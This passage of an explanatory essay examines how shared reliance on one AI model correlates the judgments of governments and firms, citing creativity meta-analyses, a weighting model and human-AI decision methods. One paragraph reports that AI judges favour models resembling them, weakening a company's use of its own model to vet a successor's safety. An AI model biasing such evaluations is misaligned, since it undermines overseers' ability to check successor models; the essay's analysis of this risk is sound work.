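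|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (the novices) | 87% | 21% | 0.4% |
| 80% (the preprint) | 99.97% | 94% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sceptical officials are a strong safeguard when all the governments must agree but a weak one when any government can act alone. The figures in the last column of the first two rows are probably too optimistic, because officials would tend to accept the same plausible mistakes. Volunteers and novices may also follow advice more or less readily than officials would, so the percentages illustrate the range and don't predict how any government would behave.

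### Individual creativity and collective variety

An AI adviser can also suggest possibilities, such as ways altered mosquitoes might disrupt an ecosystem, and a group that thinks of more possibilities is less likely to overlook one. Hatmi describes a product-design experiment in which nine participants who asked ChatGPT to help them invent a toy all named their toys "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Participants without AI each came up with a different idea.

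The essay also cites a meta-analysis, which it says covers 379 experimental conditions, for the finding that AI raises individual creative performance by 0.27 and lowers collective diversity by 0.86. Those figures come from *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which counts 28 studies, 8,214 participants and 127 effect sizes. The two effects are measured in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scores higher on creativity than about 61% of people without it, and the average work done with AI is less varied than about 81% of the work done without it.

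There is less evidence for the loss of diversity than for the gain. The gain of +0.27 comes from 21 comparisons in 12 studies, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.53. The loss of −0.86 comes from six comparisons in four studies, with a range of −1.33 to −0.40. Without one outlying result it falls to −0.66, which is still substantial. Holzner and colleagues caution that the finding may not hold beyond GPT-4 and text-based tasks.

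In their results, laypeople gained clearly from AI (+0.65), but academics and people in business showed no gain, and diversity still fell sharply among academics. If the same held for government advisers, who are mostly experts, AI might make their ideas more similar without making them better. This is only a possibility, because there are too few diversity comparisons to establish it.

A later meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), covered more experiments on diversity, with 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. It found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. AI help therefore probably makes people's work more alike, but −0.86 may overstate the effect. All these experiments measured variety in creative work, not how many real dangers a group failed to think of.

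### Leaders and their private information

None of these experiments involved people with the power to start a war or approve a gene drive, so any conclusion about leaders has to be inferred from people with less power, less expert help and less at stake. None of the studies documents a case in which rival powers made an irreversible decision on the same model's advice. This is only weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because the researchers were studying other things and governments seldom publish the analysis behind such decisions.

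Businesses already rely on a small number of AI suppliers. Hatmi cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that three providers receive 88% of companies' spending on AI. Hatmi also reports that the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, has identified uniform models and reliance on a few suppliers as weaknesses.

Reliance on one AI model would concentrate judgment in a way that reliance on one human expert does not. When a minister disagrees with a colleague, either may persuade the other, and the colleague can apply what they learned in the next meeting. A minister who argues with a chatbot usually changes only that conversation, and ministers elsewhere still consult the same model. Anyone who trained the model badly or tampered with it could mislead every government using it at once.

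Governments might also absorb the model's values. Five governments could agree on the facts about a mosquito and still disagree about how much ecological risk is worth taking to prevent malaria deaths. If they all adopted one model's view of that trade-off, they would lose a useful disagreement. No measure of correlated error would detect the loss, because the question has no agreed right answer.

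The main reply is that leaders, unlike volunteers in an experiment, can draw on ministries, intelligence services and allies, and may distrust a model built by a company in a rival country. Private information keeps governments' judgments from converging as long as leaders give it enough weight.

A simple model shows how much weight is enough. Suppose that each of five governments combines an AI's estimate with an equally accurate, independent estimate from its own staff, giving the AI a weight of w and the staff 1 − w. Let the error of each source have a variance of 1. Then

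- each government's combined error has variance w² + (1 − w)²;
- the errors of any two governments have correlation w² / (w² + (1 − w)²);
- the average of the five governments' estimates has error variance w² + (1 − w)²/5.

| Weight on the AI | Error variance of one government | Correlation between two governments | Error variance of the five governments' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.20 |
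| 17% (one sixth) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

A government that wants the most accurate estimate for itself should give the AI half the weight. But the average of the five governments' estimates is most accurate when each gives the AI only one sixth, which counts the AI once, as a sixth panel of experts. Each government therefore has a reason to give the AI three times the weight that is best for their joint judgment. The hiring model has a similar conflict, but here it arises even if every government has the same aims, because each is trying to be right on its own. The conflict applies when the outcome depends on the governments' combined judgment, as in a vote. If any one government can act alone, overlapping errors have the partly protective effect described earlier.

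The calculation also assumes that the staff form their view without the AI. Suppose a leader gives half the weight to the AI and half to a staff report, but the staff gave the same AI half the weight when they wrote it. The AI's total weight is then 75%, and the correlation between two such governments is 0.9. If the staff had relied on a summary whose authors did the same, the AI's weight would be 87.5%. The leader would believe the report was a separate source, though most of it repeated the AI's answer.

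Secret intelligence partly protects governments from sharing the same errors. Governments that consult the same model may get different answers if each supplies its own classified reports. Errors in the reports would then differ between governments, but errors in the model's reasoning would still be common to all.

This problem would be worse at an AI company that used its own model to judge whether the next one was safe. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, and a successor trained on similar data by the same developer is likely to resemble its judge closely. Human staff could compensate by assessing the new model themselves before reading the AI's verdict.

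Crisis simulations could test some of these possibilities. Researchers could give several teams of officials the same crisis with different secret information, let some teams share a model while others use different ones or none, and count how often all the teams endorse the same mistaken act. They would learn more from this than from a simulation in which language models play every head of state, which would show what the models choose when nobody overrules them but not whether leaders follow their advice. People in an exercise don't face the consequences of being wrong, though, which might make them more willing than a real leader to accept the advice.

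### Judging before consulting

Governments could keep their judgments more independent by reaching a view before they see the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which an AI recommends and a person accepts or rejects, with a method called the hybrid confirmation tree. In this method, a person and an AI judge the case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. It beat the usual arrangement on all ten datasets, covering areas such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. Berger argues that this is because people aren't good enough at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

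Suppose people are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, with independent errors. The first person and the AI are both right in 68% of cases, both wrong in 3%, and disagree in the remaining 29%. A second person decides only the disagreements and gets 80% of them right, which brings the total to 91.2%.

The 3% of cases in which the first person and the AI are both wrong get no further review. If the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, as Spiro's account of inherited human biases would suggest, that share grows. If it were 10%, the method would be right 87% of the time, only slightly better than the AI alone. For dangerous organisms, a government could send every case to a second reviewer unless both the first person and the AI found a danger, but this would lose most of the staff time saved.

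The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups combining human experts and AI systems diagnosed patients significantly more accurately than groups of only humans or only AI systems. That gain would probably shrink if the humans had already adopted the AI's answer.

Consulting several AI systems is a weaker remedy, partly because their errors overlap and partly because people have trouble using conflicting advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 study, people used advice from panels of AIs to predict others' income, criminal reoffending and dating. With a panel of five, people became more accurate when four of the AIs agreed. When the panel was almost evenly split, their accuracy didn't improve on any of the three tasks. A government could still treat a split as a warning to wait and gather more evidence, which matters more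 when the act can't be undone.

Hatmi's essay compares some of these remedies in a simulation of a 200-employee company. Unmanaged use of AI cut average errors by 38% but raised the worst quarterly losses by 56%. This result depends on the assumption that in 8% of quarters the AI becomes less reliable just as a crisis begins. Spreading work across AI suppliers reduced the worst-case exposure by about 15%, and making employees record their own judgment before consulting the AI reduced it by 36%. Recording judgments first also lowered output, and Hatmi argues that no company would adopt it alone while competitors kept the faster arrangement.

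Competing governments might be reluctant for the same reason, but they could take a less demanding step to make shared advice easier to detect. Spiro suggests that regulators consider requiring organizations to disclose which AI tools they use in important forecasts, and assessing how varied those tools are when several organizations use AI to evaluate the same risk. If governments disclosed the models they had consulted, an official could tell whether five approvals came from five models or from one.
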